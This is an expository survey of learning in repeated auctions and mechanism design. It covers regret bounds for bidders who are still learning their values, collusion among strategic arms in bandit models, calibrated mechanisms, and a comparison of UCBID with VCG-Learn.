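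A bidder with fixed values never needs to know the competing bids in a second-price auction, but a bidder who is still learning her values does need to learn about them. She can't observe competing bids above her own, but Heymann and Sakhi prove that she only has to know their distribution up to the highest bid she would make under the best strategy.

A simple method is to bid the highest possible value for N₁ episodes, estimate both curves, and then follow the resulting strategy. The estimates are off by about 1/√N₁, but the loss per episode is only about the square of this, 1/N₁. A slightly wrong bid rarely changes who wins, and when it does, winning and losing were almost equally good. The total loss is therefore about

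N₁ + N/N₁

which is smallest when N₁ is about √N, and is then also of order √N. VCG-Learn's losses grow faster because an error in a price transfers its full amount every time.

Another method uses an upper confidence bound for the recovery curve and a lower one for the chance of winning, both of which raise its bids. If both curves consist of straight segments with known breakpoints, the method's regret grows roughly like log N, and no method can do better than log N in the worst case. For general smooth curves, its regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than about N^(1/3). The experiments cover a single simulated market and agree with the theory. Heymann and Sakhi assume throughout that the bidder knows how often auctions arrive and how long episodes last.

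### When the other side reacts

Regret takes the competing bids as given, so it can miss the harm done by a seller who adjusts to a bidder's bids. Suppose a bidder values an item at 0.6 and faces only a reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. If the seller keeps the reserve just under her last bid and she always bids 0.6, she soon pays 0.59. No fixed bid would have done better against those reserves, so her regret is zero. If she had always bid 0.3, she would have paid 0.29.

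*Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) surveys how bidders can exploit sellers who learn from past bids. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for low-regret algorithms for bidders that a strategic auctioneer can't exploit, though its bidders already know their values.

A seller who uses a low-regret algorithm can be just as vulnerable. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models a seller who picks one of several agents in each round. The chosen agent receives a private reward and decides how much of it to pass on to the seller, who sees only that amount. A firm that repeatedly hires one of several contractors is in a similar position.

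Suppose agent 1's reward is always 1 and agent 2's is always 0.8. If they compete, agent 1 passes on slightly more than 0.8, the seller nearly always picks her, and she keeps about 0.2 per round. If neither passes on anything, a typical algorithm picks each about half the time, and both do better, keeping about 0.5 and 0.4 per round on average.

The algorithm's regret guarantee helps to enforce it. When both rewards are 1 and the agents can see each other's payments, each threatens to pay the seller her full reward in every round once the other pays anything. After that, a cheater profits only in rounds where the seller picks her although she pays less than her rival. Those rounds are the algorithm's mistakes, so if its regret is at most δ, she gains at most δ + 1 by cheating.

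Agents can collude even when they see only whom the seller picks. An agent who has fallen behind passes the seller a tiny amount until she regains her share. With rewards of 1 and 0.8 and an algorithm whose regret is about √(T log T), the seller would get at most about 61,000 over a million rounds, compared with roughly 800,000 if the agents competed. Braverman and colleagues prove only that this collusive equilibrium exists. Agents might not find it, since each has to work out how likely the algorithm is to pick her next.

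A different rule gets the seller almost all of the second-highest average reward, which is the most any truthful mechanism can guarantee:

1. The seller picks every agent once and treats the amount w she passes on as a report of her average reward.
2. He then keeps picking the agent with the highest report, as long as she passes on the second-highest report every time.
3. At the end, he gives agents bonus rounds in which they keep everything, and their number grows with log w.

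For an agent with average reward μ, the first payment is w and the bonus rounds add μ × log w, apart from a constant. The difference is largest when w equals μ, so she reports honestly. If agents don't know their averages, the seller can first let them keep all their rewards for about T^(2/3) rounds in total. This costs him about another T^(2/3), and agents can then gain at most a small amount per round by lying. The free trials serve the same purpose as in VCG-Learn, except that here the agents do the learning.

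### Learning what the seller knows

Participants may also learn something the seller would rather keep private. In an example from Doval and Smolin's *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2026), the seller knows whether demand is low or high, and the two are equally likely. The buyer values the item at either 0.5 or 1, with a 1/3 chance of the higher value when demand is low and a 2/3 chance when it is high.

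In a single sale, the seller can take the buyer's entire value by giving the item away when demand is low and charging 1.5 when it is high. A high-value buyer believes demand is high with probability 2/3, so she expects to pay 1. A low-value buyer expects to pay 0.5. Either buyer is just willing to accept the deal before seeing the price, and the seller earns 0.75 on average.

If demand stays the same and the seller repeats the offer, the buyer learns from one purchase which price she will face. She then leaves if it is 1.5 and stays if it is zero, so the seller earns nothing in the long run. The seller does best to charge 0.5 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, which earns 0.58 on average.

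Doval and Smolin call a mechanism calibrated if agents still want to take part and report honestly after learning everything that repeated use reveals. When the seller's information doesn't affect how much the agents value an allocation, he can do no better than to act as if everyone had that information. When a single, infinitely patient agent faces the same mechanism forever, the outcomes possible in the long run are exactly those that calibrated mechanisms can achieve. Letting the rules depend on past reports doesn't help the seller when payments are possible. These results describe the long-run outcome of learning, not how long it takes or what the seller earns in the meantime.

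### Compared with learning by the mechanism

| | VCG-Learn | UCBID and WIN-EXP |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the trials | Mostly the seller, who gives items away | The bidder, who buys every item she learns from |
| Whose data the learner must trust | The agents' reports of their rewards | Nobody else's for UCBID, the seller's curves for WIN-EXP |
| What regret compares with | VCG with known values, for the agents and the seller | The best fixed bid for one bidder, given what others bid |
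| Worst-case growth of regret | T^(2/3) | √T |

A bidder who does her own learning can keep her revenue figures private, and she has no reason to falsify figures that only she uses. But she has to pay for her own trials, and she may run too few. A seller can share this cost without doing the learning. Feng and colleagues cite a result by Nishanth Dikkala and Éva Tardos that a seller can raise his revenue by giving new bidders an initial credit to experiment with.

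The lower rate of regret doesn't mean that learning bidders come closer to VCG. Suppose two agents value an item at 0.9 and 0.6, and both use UCBID. The item goes to the agent with the higher upper bound, so the auction behaves like the upper-confidence rule for bandits. Over a million rounds, the agent with the lower value wins only about 220 times, which reduces total welfare by about 70.

Agent 1, however, pays about 0.9 in most rounds instead of the VCG price of 0.6, and ends up about 300,000 worse off than under VCG. Whenever agent 2 hasn't won for a while, her margin grows and her bid gradually rises until she wins again, so her bid stays close to agent 1's. Agent 2's regret is still small, because no fixed bid would have earned her much against agent 1.

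Agent 1 could do much better by bidding zero for the first 10,000 rounds. Agent 2 would win them all, learn that the item is worth about 0.6 to her, and never bid much above 0.65 again. Agent 1 would then gain about 250,000 over the remaining rounds.
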